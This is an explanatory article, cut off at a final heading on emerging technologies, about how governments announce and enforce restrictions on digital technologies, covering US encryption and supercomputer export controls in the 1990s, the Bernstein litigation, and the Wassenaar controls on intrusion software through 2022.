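# Announced and enforced restrictions on digital technologies: from encryption exports to AI models

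## How a restriction moves from announcement to enforcement

Governments restrict digital technologies to protect national security, privacy, the power supply or their own industries. Since 1991 they have limited the export of encryption software, the sale of hacking tools, the use of certain phone apps, the mining of cryptocurrency, the export of chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and, most recently, AI models. Some of these limits are bans, while others require sellers to ask permission first or to report what they sell. A restriction usually begins when an official announces it. It affects sellers and users only after lawyers have turned the announcement into legal text and an agency has begun to apply that text.

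A restriction's scope is the range of goods, people and acts it covers, and it can change between announcement and enforcement. *Announced scope* is what officials first said the restriction would cover, *written scope* is what the binding legal text covers, and *enforced scope* is what the government in practice prevents, licenses or punishes. *Narrowing* is a loss of scope between announcement and enforcement, which can come through exemptions, higher thresholds, delay, court orders or inaction. *Closing the gap* happens when an agency later enforces more strictly, or legislators add new text, until practice matches what officials first announced. In *over-compliance*, firms stop more than the order requires because they cannot separate what it bans from what it allows.

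### From speech to changed behaviour

A restriction starts with a speech, a press release or an executive order, which may describe its scope in a single sentence. In the United States, an executive order binds federal agencies, but on technology it often only directs a department to write rules, and the department then has to settle the definitions.

The department may next publish a *proposed rule*, a draft open to comment. Firms that stand to lose sales have the strongest reason to comment, and they tend to ask for higher thresholds and more exceptions. The scope can also grow if a commenter points out a loophole and the drafters close it. The draft itself restricts nothing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied that principle in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The decision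 cites an earlier case in which GAO found that a standards agency's draft guidance was not a rule, because the agency still meant to revise it and the draft changed nobody's rights or duties.

A *final rule* binds once the whole process is complete, but an *interim final rule* binds while the agency is still taking comments, which is useful when advance warning would let buyers stock up. Many American rules on technology exports come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls on civilian technology. Under a 2018 statute, according to GAO, Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, requires licences for them, and has sole responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the controls. Commerce can therefore change the scope of the controls at several points without a new vote in Congress. Agencies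 must still send Congress each new rule before it takes effect, and for 60 days Congress can use a special procedure to disapprove the rule and strip it of force.

BIS can also impose a restriction without public rulemaking by notifying one company, in an *is-informed letter*, that it needs a licence for a named item. A restriction's scope can therefore grow overnight, and outsiders may not notice. The US government added such a letter to its limits on AI models in June 2026. The congressional review does not cover rules that address one identified party, and a letter to a single firm appears to be such a rule.

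Once a restriction is legally binding, its opponents can challenge it in court. A *court injunction* is a judge's order that forbids the government from enforcing a restriction, often while the lawsuit continues. It may suspend the whole restriction or protect only the people who sued.

A rule also has an *effective date*, when it becomes law, and sometimes a later *compliance date*, when firms must start to obey. BIS published an interim final rule on AI chips and model weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training) on 15 January 2025, with effect from 13 January. According to GAO, the rule set 15 May as the general compliance date and gave firms until January 2026 for some provisions. Exporters therefore did not have to follow the rule for its first four months. Sales made between the two dates escape such a rule, and buyers who know the compliance date is coming can order early.

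Two days before that May date, the Commerce Department announced a *non-enforcement policy*, an official statement that it would not apply a rule still on the books. Such a policy goes further than a postponement. GAO compared it with the Department of Education's twelve-month "On-Ramp" for student borrowers, during which payments stayed due and interest kept accruing, and the department only delayed the penalties. An agency that tells its staff to ignore a rule altogether suspends the duties themselves, although the rule's text is unchanged.

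Licensing comes next. An *export licence* is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or destination. The applicant describes the item, its value and its purpose, names the end user, and usually includes that user's promise not to divert the item. Officials can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions such as record-keeping and regular reports. Each licence allows a sale that the rule restricts. A slow office restricts sales further, because an undecided application blocks a sale just as a refusal would, at least for as long as the buyer is willing to wait.

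After that, enforcement depends on what officials can find out. Inspectors check records and end users and look for *diversion*, in which controlled goods reach a forbidden user through a permitted buyer or country. Penalties come late. In July 2026 Britain's tax and customs authority, HMRC, announced its largest fine yet for breaches of export controls, a £6.4 million settlement with Airbus over parts for a military transport aircraft. An audit had found the irregularities in 2022.

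The last stage is a change in what people do, which can happen before the other stages. Some firms stop selling on the day of the speech, and others redesign a product so that it falls just under a threshold. Official statements can change behavior even when they aren't issued as rules. GAO has held that supervisory letters from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a substantial impact because they shaped how banks ran their internal operations.

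### Law in books and law in action

Legal scholars were writing about the gap between law as written and law as practiced long before computers existed. *Law in Books and Law in Action*, a 1910 article by the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound, opens with a scene from Mark Twain in which Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn try to dig their friend Jim out of a locked cabin. Tom has read that prisoners always dig with a knife, so the boys use knives until about midnight, blistering their hands and making little progress. Tom then throws his knife away and asks Huck for another. He throws that one away too and asks again for a knife, until Huck understands and brings him a pickaxe.

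Pound used "law in books" to mean the written law and "law in action" to mean chiefly what courts did with it. He thought lawyers had always kept the old rule in words while doing something more convenient. He attributed the gap to a legal profession closed to new knowledge about society, legislation too rigid for the cases it had to cover, and slow, expensive administrative machinery. Some departures from the written law were welcome, as when judges corrected a plain injustice over property.

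Pound did not clearly separate the gap between statutes and court rulings from the gap between legal doctrine and what people actually do. For an export ban, the first gap shows up in judgments and the second in shipping records. Pound's distinction also starts from the written law, so it does not cover promises that officials make before anyone drafts a text.

Political scientists have often drawn the line between making and implementing a policy at the formal decision. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), Van Meter and Van Horn say implementation begins only after legislators have passed a law and committed funds, or after a court has ruled. A study of implementation that uses this definition will not count scope lost between a speech and a statute, but narrowing includes that loss.

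### The arithmetic of many approvals

The best-known study of why adopted policies fail is Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984), which follows a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes how the agency meant to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and to lease the terminal to a company that would expand and hire minority workers. Congress had provided the money, local leaders seemed to support the project, and there was little open conflict. Several years later, almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character": many participants had to give approvals, and agreements had to hold once made.

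They called this the complexity of joint action and put it in terms of probability. Suppose a project needs *n* approvals, each comes with probability *p*, and no approval affects another. The chance that all of them arrive is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. High odds at each step turn into poor odds overall:

| Chance of each approval | Chance that all 10 arrive | Chance that all 30 arrive | Approvals needed to push the chance below one half |
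|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 69 |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 14 |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 7 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 4 |

A 1974 reviewer of *Implementation*, quoted on the website Contemporary Thinkers, thought the book would leave readers wondering how any programme succeeds rather than why programmes fail.

Alexander (1989) tested the calculation in *Improbable Implementation* and found that the result depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. The weakest assumption is that approvals are independent, because an official who has approved a project once is more likely to approve it again, and a refused applicant can return with a better offer. Still, other things equal, each additional consent required gives someone another chance to stop or change the policy.

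Drafters can narrow a ban to overcome an objection, whereas a building project stops if it lacks one approval. They can drop a country or raise a threshold to win over an opponent whose support the ban needs. The approvals also protect a rule once it is binding, because an agency that wants to repeal it has to go through rulemaking again. Officials therefore have a motive to leave an unwanted rule in place and announce that they will not enforce it.

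Scholars after Pressman and Wildavsky looked beyond the number of approvals to explain why policies succeed or fail in implementation. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) groups the causes under five headings: the content of the policy, its institutional context, the commitment of the people who carry it out, their capacity, and the clients and coalitions whose interests it helps or hurts. When a policy restricts a technology, the best-organised clients are often the firms that would lose sales.

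### An invented example

Suppose a minister announces a ban on exports of a certain kind of network-scanning software, and that sellers would otherwise have made 100 sales that year of the kind the minister described.

| Point reached | Sales still covered | Lost at this step | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 100 | | |
| Binding text | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After licences and exemptions | 45 | 15 | 75% |
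| Actually stopped | 30 | 15 | 67% |

The drafters limit the rule to the fastest versions of the software and leave out allied countries, so it covers 60 of 100 sales. Exemptions release ten of these, and the licensing office approves five more. Sellers make 15 of the remaining 45 sales anyway, some through a reseller in a third country and some because nobody checks. The rule therefore stops 30 sales. The shares left after each step multiply, as the approvals did in Oakland: 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.30.

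Writing the text accounted for 40 of the 70 sales lost. Licensing and enforcement each let 15 through, but enforcement let through a larger share of the sales that reached it, one in three against one in four. An auditor who compared practice only with the text would find that half of the sales it covered were not stopped, and would miss the 40 already lost. The enforced scope is 35 sales, made up of the 30 that were stopped and the five that were licensed, which count because officials examined them and could have refused them.

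If cautious sellers over-complied and also gave up eight sales that the text did not cover, the trade figures would show 38 lost sales, and the ban would look more thorough than it was. If the government extended the rule to slower versions the next year, covering 20 more sales, the written scope would rise to 80 and the gap would narrow.

### Why announced scope is hard to measure

The least certain number in the example is the 100. Suppose the minister's department issued a fact sheet on the day of the speech that described only 70 of those sales. Drafting then loses 10 sales instead of 40, and licensing and evasion become the larger losses, at 15 each. The rule and its enforcement are unchanged, so where the restriction lost most of its force depends on whether the speech or the fact sheet counts as the announcement.

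Officials often leave their announcements open to interpretation. When the Commerce Department gave up enforcing its AI chip rule in May 2025, it wrote in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission of the rule, and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the process. Eugene Bardach, whom Najam quotes, thought such vagueness generally arises because a policy has to work on paper, but its sponsors also have to put it into slogans that please political leaders and their constituencies. These slogans rarely include details such as a threshold or a list of exempt countries.

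Governments sometimes announce a strong restriction as a bargaining position. For example, one may threaten to ban a foreign company's product outright because it wants the company to sell a subsidiary, move its data or accept inspections. If the company gives way and the ban never takes effect, the restriction will be measured as having narrowed completely, even though the government may have got what it wanted. Such motives are hard to establish from outside, and an official whose ban has collapsed has an incentive to claim afterwards that it was only an opening bid. It is therefore safer to take the announced scope literally from the first official statement, and to record any document from the same day that contradicts it. Evidence for a bargaining motive must then come from what officials said or asked for before the outcome was known.

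## US export controls on encryption and fast computers, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 American law already treated almost all strong encryption as a weapon, so the baseline for measuring the scope of controls is a rule in force, not an announcement. Over the next nine years officials announced a series of changes. Most loosened the rule on certain conditions, many of which the government later dropped. The government also loosened limits on exports of fast computers in much the same way during that decade.

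### Why the law treated encryption as a weapon

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cipher machines were armed forces and governments. In 1954 the US government put encryption on the Munitions List, the catalogue of military goods that nobody may export without the State Department's permission. Encryption stayed on the list even after banks began to need it for wire transfers in the 1960s and the government adopted a cipher for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in the 1970s. Ciphers written as software needed the same permission as the machines.

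The government wanted to go on reading foreign messages. A senior State Department official, whose declaration Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, quoted at length, said the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to keep information from the United States. President Clinton added a legal argument in 1996. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the President's view was that the government controlled encryption software for what it does on a computer, whatever ideas its text might convey. (The bureau took its present name, BIS, in 2002.)

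### What a key length is

An encryption key is a number, and a key of *n* bits (binary digits, each 0 or 1) has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one after another and will on average find the right one halfway through. Each added bit therefore doubles the work of guessing, and going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Encrypting with a 128-bit key, however, usually takes hardly more computing than with a 40-bit one.

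*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), by seven cryptographers and computer scientists, calculates how long the search would take for attackers with different budgets. The last column below extends its figures by the same doubling.

| | 40 bits | 56 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible keys | 1.1 trillion | 72 quadrillion | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
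| $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years | 7 × 10²¹ years |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ years |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 5 × 10¹⁶ years |
| $300 million of custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ years |

IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. According to the paper, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted looser export rules, commissioned the work. Later events supported most of the paper's analysis. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost about $250,000. This was far slower than the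 three hours in the table, but fast enough to show that 56 bits no longer protected anything valuable.

### The 40-bit allowance and the PGP investigation

Software companies wanted their products taken off the Munitions List. In 1992 their trade body, the Software Publishers Association, reached a deal with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Programs that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's lighter controls after a review of seven or 15 days. Longer keys still needed case-by-case approval, which officials gave for some uses, such as 56-bit DES in financial transactions.

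The allowance covered what the deal had promised, and companies designed their products to fit it. Netscape published a US edition of its web browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition that revealed 88 of the 128 bits, leaving 40 secret. Two French graduate students broke one of those 40-bit keys in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers.

The general ban had already been tested in June 1991, when someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a strong encryption program by the American software engineer Phil Zimmermann, to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. He denied having put the program on the Internet. According to *Zimmermann case dropped* in The Irish Times, his defence lawyer, Philip Dubois, said that Zimmermann had given it to friends as a political statement and had never exported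 it intentionally.

On 11 January 1996 prosecutors closed their investigation of Zimmermann without charging anyone or giving reasons. Prosecutor William Keane told the press, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export", according to *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996), a post to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts. No court had ruled on whether posting a program online amounted to exporting it. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department defined "export" to include putting encryption software on any site that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against its transfer abroad. The written rules thus came to cover the conduct for which Zimmermann had been investigated.

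### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced a different approach, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. During a call the chip also sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could collect the two halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key and listen.

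The announcement referred to protecting Americans' calls and keeping them open to lawful wiretaps, but the government had no power to make anyone use the chip. According to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a summary from the time, the administration was not seeking any law to restrict encryption inside the United States. The standard issued in 1994 was for federal agencies, and it was voluntary. That year Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the extra block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks, about 65,000 on average, until one passed, and then talk with full encryption while the police held keys that could not decrypt the call. Manufacturers did not take up the chip, and by 1996 the government had given up on it. The policy had depended on buyers choosing a telephone that the government could listen to, when stronger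 software without that feature was already free to download.

### The 1996 bargain: 56 bits for key recovery

The administration next tried to get the same access through export rules. On 1 October 1996 it announced a plan to make it easier for Americans to use stronger encryption, with a worldwide key recovery system. Key recovery lets officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. On 15 November Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. In a memorandum in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), he cited encryption's growing civilian use and the market's importance to the US economy. Encryption would return to the Munitions List if a new export statute could not maintain adequate controls.

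The rule appeared on 30 December 1996, and its conditions were stricter than the announcement had suggested. A company could export 56-bit products only if it filed a plan for building or selling recoverable ones. It had to renew the permission every six months by meeting the plan's milestones, and the arrangement would end on 31 December 1998. Recoverable products of any key length could go to all but seven countries once the government had approved an agent to hold the keys. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could still be released from the encryption controls after a one-time review, which could take as little as seven days, and then needed no individual licence. Most other encryption products needed a licence for every country except Canada, and applicants had to allow 40 days for one.

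The rules let source code, the human-readable form of a program, leave the country freely on paper but not on a disk, although the bureau reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan. In 1997 volunteers in Europe used this exemption to scan printed books of PGP's source code and rebuild the program. Clinton had also ruled that the controls would apply even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the facts about those products were too sensitive for judges to review. Exporters therefore could not use the usual argument that a control was pointless because foreigners already had the goods.

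Some companies shipped 56-bit products on these terms. The bureau had told certain exporters of recoverable products to name a key recovery agent by 31 December 1998, but a new rule that took effect that day removed the requirement.

### The relaxations of 1998 and 2000

The White House had announced the 1998 change on 16 September. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) ended the requirements for business plans and six-monthly reviews, and let companies export most 56-bit products anywhere except the seven barred countries after one technical review. They could also export encryption of any key length to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and, in approved countries, to insurers, medical users and online merchants. Banks had received similar terms in a separate rule that September.

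The announcement had promised several industries encryption of any key length, but the drafters gave each only a narrow exception. An online merchant in an approved country could use strong encryption to take a customer's booking for an airline ticket, but not for general messaging. Non-American drug makers, military hospitals and merchants that made weapons did not qualify for an exception. Chips and toolkits that a foreign company might build into its own products needed a licence unless they went to American subsidiaries.

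A year later, on 16 September 1999, the White House announced that it would end the sector-by-sector approach. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, companies could export encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer after a technical review, and could ship if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete request. Retail products could also go to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. The seven countries (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) remained closed. A programmer who published source code without charging a licence fee had only to email the bureau the web address, and posting the code where anyone could download it no longer counted as knowingly exporting it to one of those countries.

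The control that remained was mostly a review. In fiscal year 2002 the Commerce Department received 915 requests covering 1,538 products and classified nearly three-quarters of them as retail, which meant they could be exported to almost any buyer. Those products still counted towards the enforced scope, but officials must have stopped few sales.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the program, the paper and a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued, and in 1995 the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence.

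In 1996, a federal court in California ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rule was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. After the Commerce Department took over the controls, the same court struck down its rule in 1997 and barred the department from enforcing it. The government obtained a stay, so exporters still had to follow the rule during the appeal.

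On 6 May 1999 the appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. Courts permit a licensing scheme for speech only if it has three safeguards: a short and definite time limit, prompt review by a judge, and a requirement that the censor go to court and prove the case for suppression. The export rules had none of these. Officials had 90 days to decide an application, but they could refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no judge could review a refusal. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The court did not find that all software is expressive or settle how strictly judges should examine such a rule, and it left the privacy rights of people who use encryption "for another day". Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was closer to a tool than to speech, because most people who export it want to use it to scramble messages, not to discuss it. A federal court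 in Ohio had taken that view in 1998, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger.

The appeals ruling never took effect. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced the new policy, the court voted to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The January 2000 rule then removed most of what Bernstein objected to. In April 2000 another appeals court reversed the Ohio decision and held that source code is protected speech, but it sent Junger's case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules. Bernstein challenged those rules as well, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the case until the government made a concrete threat. No appeals court finally decided whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code.

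### Fast computers

The government also limited exports of fast computers, which can help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and required a licence above a threshold, as it later did with AI chips. The trouble was that ordinary machines kept getting faster. Officials raised the line that defined a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In January 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers, and freed exports to the closest allies altogether. The tightest thresholds short of an embargo applied to about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel:

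| Step | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 rule | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 announcement | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 announcement | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 announcement | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 announcement | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The civilian threshold rose about twelvefold in five years and the military one more than fortyfold. Congress tried to slow these increases in 1997, after reports that Russian weapons laboratories had obtained American computers. It passed a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries these thresholds covered, and that made the President wait 180 days before raising that level. Ordinary products overtook the limit during the wait. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, with footage of tanks and the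 claim that the government classed it as a weapon.

Prosecutors did enforce the rules on the fastest computers. In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and was fined $8.5 million.

### Why the controls gave way

The usual explanation for the end of the encryption controls is that anyone can copy software. PGP spread around the world for free within days of its release, and no licensing office could recall it. By this account, the controls could never have worked, and the government dropped them when it realized this.

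The ease of copying software limited what the controls could do, but it does not explain well when the government relaxed them. PGP was abroad in 1991, yet the government kept a 40-bit limit on most commercial software for another five years and tied the next relaxation to key recovery. Netscape's browser was as easy to copy as PGP, but the company obeyed the rule because it had offices, customers and revenue to lose. The rule therefore restrained sellers even though it could not stop copying. The government also raised its export thresholds for supercomputers, even though they cannot be copied over the Internet.

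Lost sales fit the sequence better. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a two-year study requested by Congress, weighed the needs of intelligence gathering against those of American business. According to Tech Monitor, its committee of 16 advised that 56-bit DES products should be easy to export, that the government should raise the threshold periodically, and that it should not push key escrow (deposit of keys with a third party) aggressively. The government allowed 56-bit exports in December 1996, but with the key recovery conditions, which it took two more years to drop. It relaxed the rules first for banks, insurers, hospitals and online shops and last for academic programmers, which also points to commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reported that the new policy appeared to satisfy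 industry, while privacy groups were still worried about surveillance.

An American exporter loses a sale only if someone else can supply the product. The National Research Council's committee warned that foreign competitors would make the sales that American companies lost. Clinton had ruled out the existence of foreign products as a ground for challenging the controls, but companies' complaints about those products still had political influence.

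The litigation seems to have mattered most for source code. The appeals court ruled four months before the September 1999 announcement, and the rule that followed gave people who published free source code nearly everything Bernstein had asked for. The risk of losing in court is a weaker explanation for the other relaxations. The government had won in Ohio and had kept its rules in force in California through the stay, and the 1998 relaxation did not help a professor who wanted to post a program.

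Disagreement among allies explains the last step in loosening US encryption controls well, but it came after most of the loosening. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among exporting countries to control a common list of goods, covered strong encryption in 1998 but left out shorter keys. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, attribute that exemption to a request from the United States and its technology industry. In 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption trade among its members. American companies had already told the Bureau of Export Administration that they feared such a step, and the bureau had promised that they would not be at a disadvantage. In October 2000 the bureau removed the 30-day wait and the licence for government buyers in the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

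Members of Congress threatened to free encryption exports by legislation, but none of their several bills became law. Five committees rewrote one of them, H.R. 850, in contradictory ways, much as Pressman and Wildavsky would have predicted for a measure that needed so many approvals. The Commerce Department could loosen its own rules without a vote in Congress, and did so while the bills were pending. I would rank lost sales first among the causes of this change, with copying, courts and allies each shaping part of the result, although evidence of the officials' own deliberations might change that order.

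### What the controls achieved

The controls weakened encryption for many people, including people in the United States, where the law did not limit it. Most companies did not want to make two versions of a product, and the administration used that reluctance to influence what Americans could buy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The policy history *export control* calls this method "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography inside and outside the United States. Netscape did make two versions, but the strong one was hard enough to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the 40-bit edition. Lotus Notes, an office messaging program, shipped abroad with 64-bit keys and gave the NSA 24 of the bits, which left the agency 40 to guess.

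Some people also did less than the rules allowed. Junger told the court in the Bernstein case that he had held back publications for fear of breaking the rules. Software vendors told the National Research Council that they had reason not to complain openly, because the same officials would decide their next application. The amount of intelligence the NSA gained from the controls is secret, so nobody outside the government can weigh that benefit against the drawbacks.

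Web servers kept accepting weak export-grade keys after the export rules ended, so that old browsers could still connect, and few operators turned the option off after 2000. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an eavesdropper tricked modern browsers and servers into using the 512-bit export keys of the 1990s and then broke those keys.

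## Controls on hacking tools and "emerging technologies", 2013–2022

Encryption controls were already in force when officials began to loosen them. Two later American efforts, one on hacking tools and one on emerging technologies such as AI, lost most of their scope before any rule took effect.

### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had put strong encryption on its common list in 1998, had 41 member states by 2015. Each December, its members revise by consensus their lists of weapons and of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides which sales to license. Members cannot veto one another's exports, although members of the arrangement's Cold War predecessor could.

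In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers and systems for monitoring traffic across a national network. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, repressive governments' use of surveillance technology prompted the change, and human rights groups strongly influenced the result.

The entry on hacking tools depends on the term *intrusion software*. To qualify, a program must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. It must also either take or alter data on the device, or divert a program from its normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy protection and software for tracking lost equipment.

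The members listed the equipment and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, technical know-how) for developing it. They did not list the software itself, so the entry covered the console from which a police force runs spyware but not the copy on a suspect's phone.

The definition also covered much of what security researchers write. They often prove that a program has a flaw by writing an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and many exploits defeat protections and run outside instructions. But the definition was also too narrow, because attackers can use many flaws without supplying their own instructions.

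### What the 2015 proposal would have caught

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. It would have required a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada. BIS said the tools included products for penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own network to find weak points. The controlled know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

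An American security company that found a flaw in a German firm's software would have needed a licence to send the firm the working details of an exploit privately. It might also have needed one to show them to a foreign colleague in the same office, because export law treats disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But the company could have posted the same details online without a licence, where attackers could also read them, because export rules do not cover published material.

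The licensing terms were also strict, with an exception only for exports to the US government or on its behalf. BIS would look favourably on sales to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to business partners in certain allied countries and to four friendly governments. It would judge the rest case by case, taking human rights into account among other factors. By default, it would refuse licences for anything that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A testing tool into which customers load their own exploits could easily have fallen under that policy.

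BIS wrote that it did not know what effect the rule would have. Although the law allowed it to issue a binding rule without first seeking comments, the agency published a draft and asked, among other things, whether the rule would harm legitimate research and companies' ability to protect their networks.

### Comments and renegotiation

The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the entries covered more than intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), which had also fought the encryption controls, filed comments, as did the Open Technology Institute (2015) jointly with other civil society groups and the computer scientist Collin Anderson. A Google spokesperson called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and FireEye, Synack and other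 security companies formed a coalition against them. The department withdrew the proposal in July 2015, the month comments closed, according to Ruohonen and Kimppa.

BIS could have rewritten its own draft, but much of the trouble came from wording on the Wassenaar lists, and the United States had committed itself to controlling everything on them. American negotiators went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 and tried to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether, but failed. In December 2017 the members published revisions that changed the loose terms "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", exempted know-how exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks, and exempted ordinary software updates.

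BIS took almost four more years to publish a binding version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), as an interim final rule on 21 October 2021. The two American texts compare as follows:

| Clause | May 2015 proposal | October 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "intrusion software" | The 2013 Wassenaar definition | The same |
| Controlled tools | For "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
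| Software updates | No exemption | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises them and they install no controlled tool or intrusion software |
| Know-how for developing intrusion software | Covered, including proprietary research on flaws | Covered, except for reporting flaws and responding to attacks |
| Sales without a licence | To Canada, and to or for the US government | To most countries, under a new exception |
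| Zero-day exploits and rootkits | Presumption of refusal | No special policy |
| Licence applications | Extra technical description, and source code on request | No extra requirements |
| Intended use | No separate test | New exception unavailable if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission |
| Network monitoring systems | Covered if they have all five listed functions | The same five functions, but the new exception applies |

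The new exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), accounts for most of the difference. A licence exception lets a seller ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets stated conditions. ACE does not cover sales to a few countries under the tightest American controls, or to most government buyers in countries that raise concerns over national security, weapons of mass destruction or arms embargoes. It also limits sales to private buyers in a smaller group of countries, but banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries there can still buy hacking tools under the exception. The Commerce Department favoured much the same customers when it relaxed the encryption rules in 1998.

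BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 licence applications a year. By its figures, about 1,870 of some 2,040 yearly shipments could go out under ACE. These numbers are rough, because no export data existed for the new categories and BIS extrapolated from general statistics on telecoms and computing. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, was much more critical of ACE, calling it "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of transactions. Exporters who cannot tell whether they qualify may apply for a licence anyway or give up the sale.

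The rule drew only 12 comments. Some said that companies needed more time to prepare, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Information Security Controls* (2022) moved the start from 19 January to 7 March 2022. The United States therefore took more than eight years to implement the 2013 entry. The delay left a limited gap in controls, since BIS believed that the encryption rules already covered most of these items.

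BIS published a final rule in the Federal Register (2022) on 26 May. It agreed to define "government end user" more precisely and to simplify a paragraph that readers had found confusing. One company objected that it would have to check whether foreign researchers were acting for a government before talking to them. BIS accepted that this would sometimes happen but kept the requirement. It added the test of intended use to the exception for encryption products, because a seller could otherwise have avoided the test by adding encryption to a hacking tool. It also corrected a passage that had accidentally let exporters send files recovered from hacked systems to anyone in Cyprus, Israel or Taiwan, rather than only to police and courts.

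### The search for "emerging technologies"

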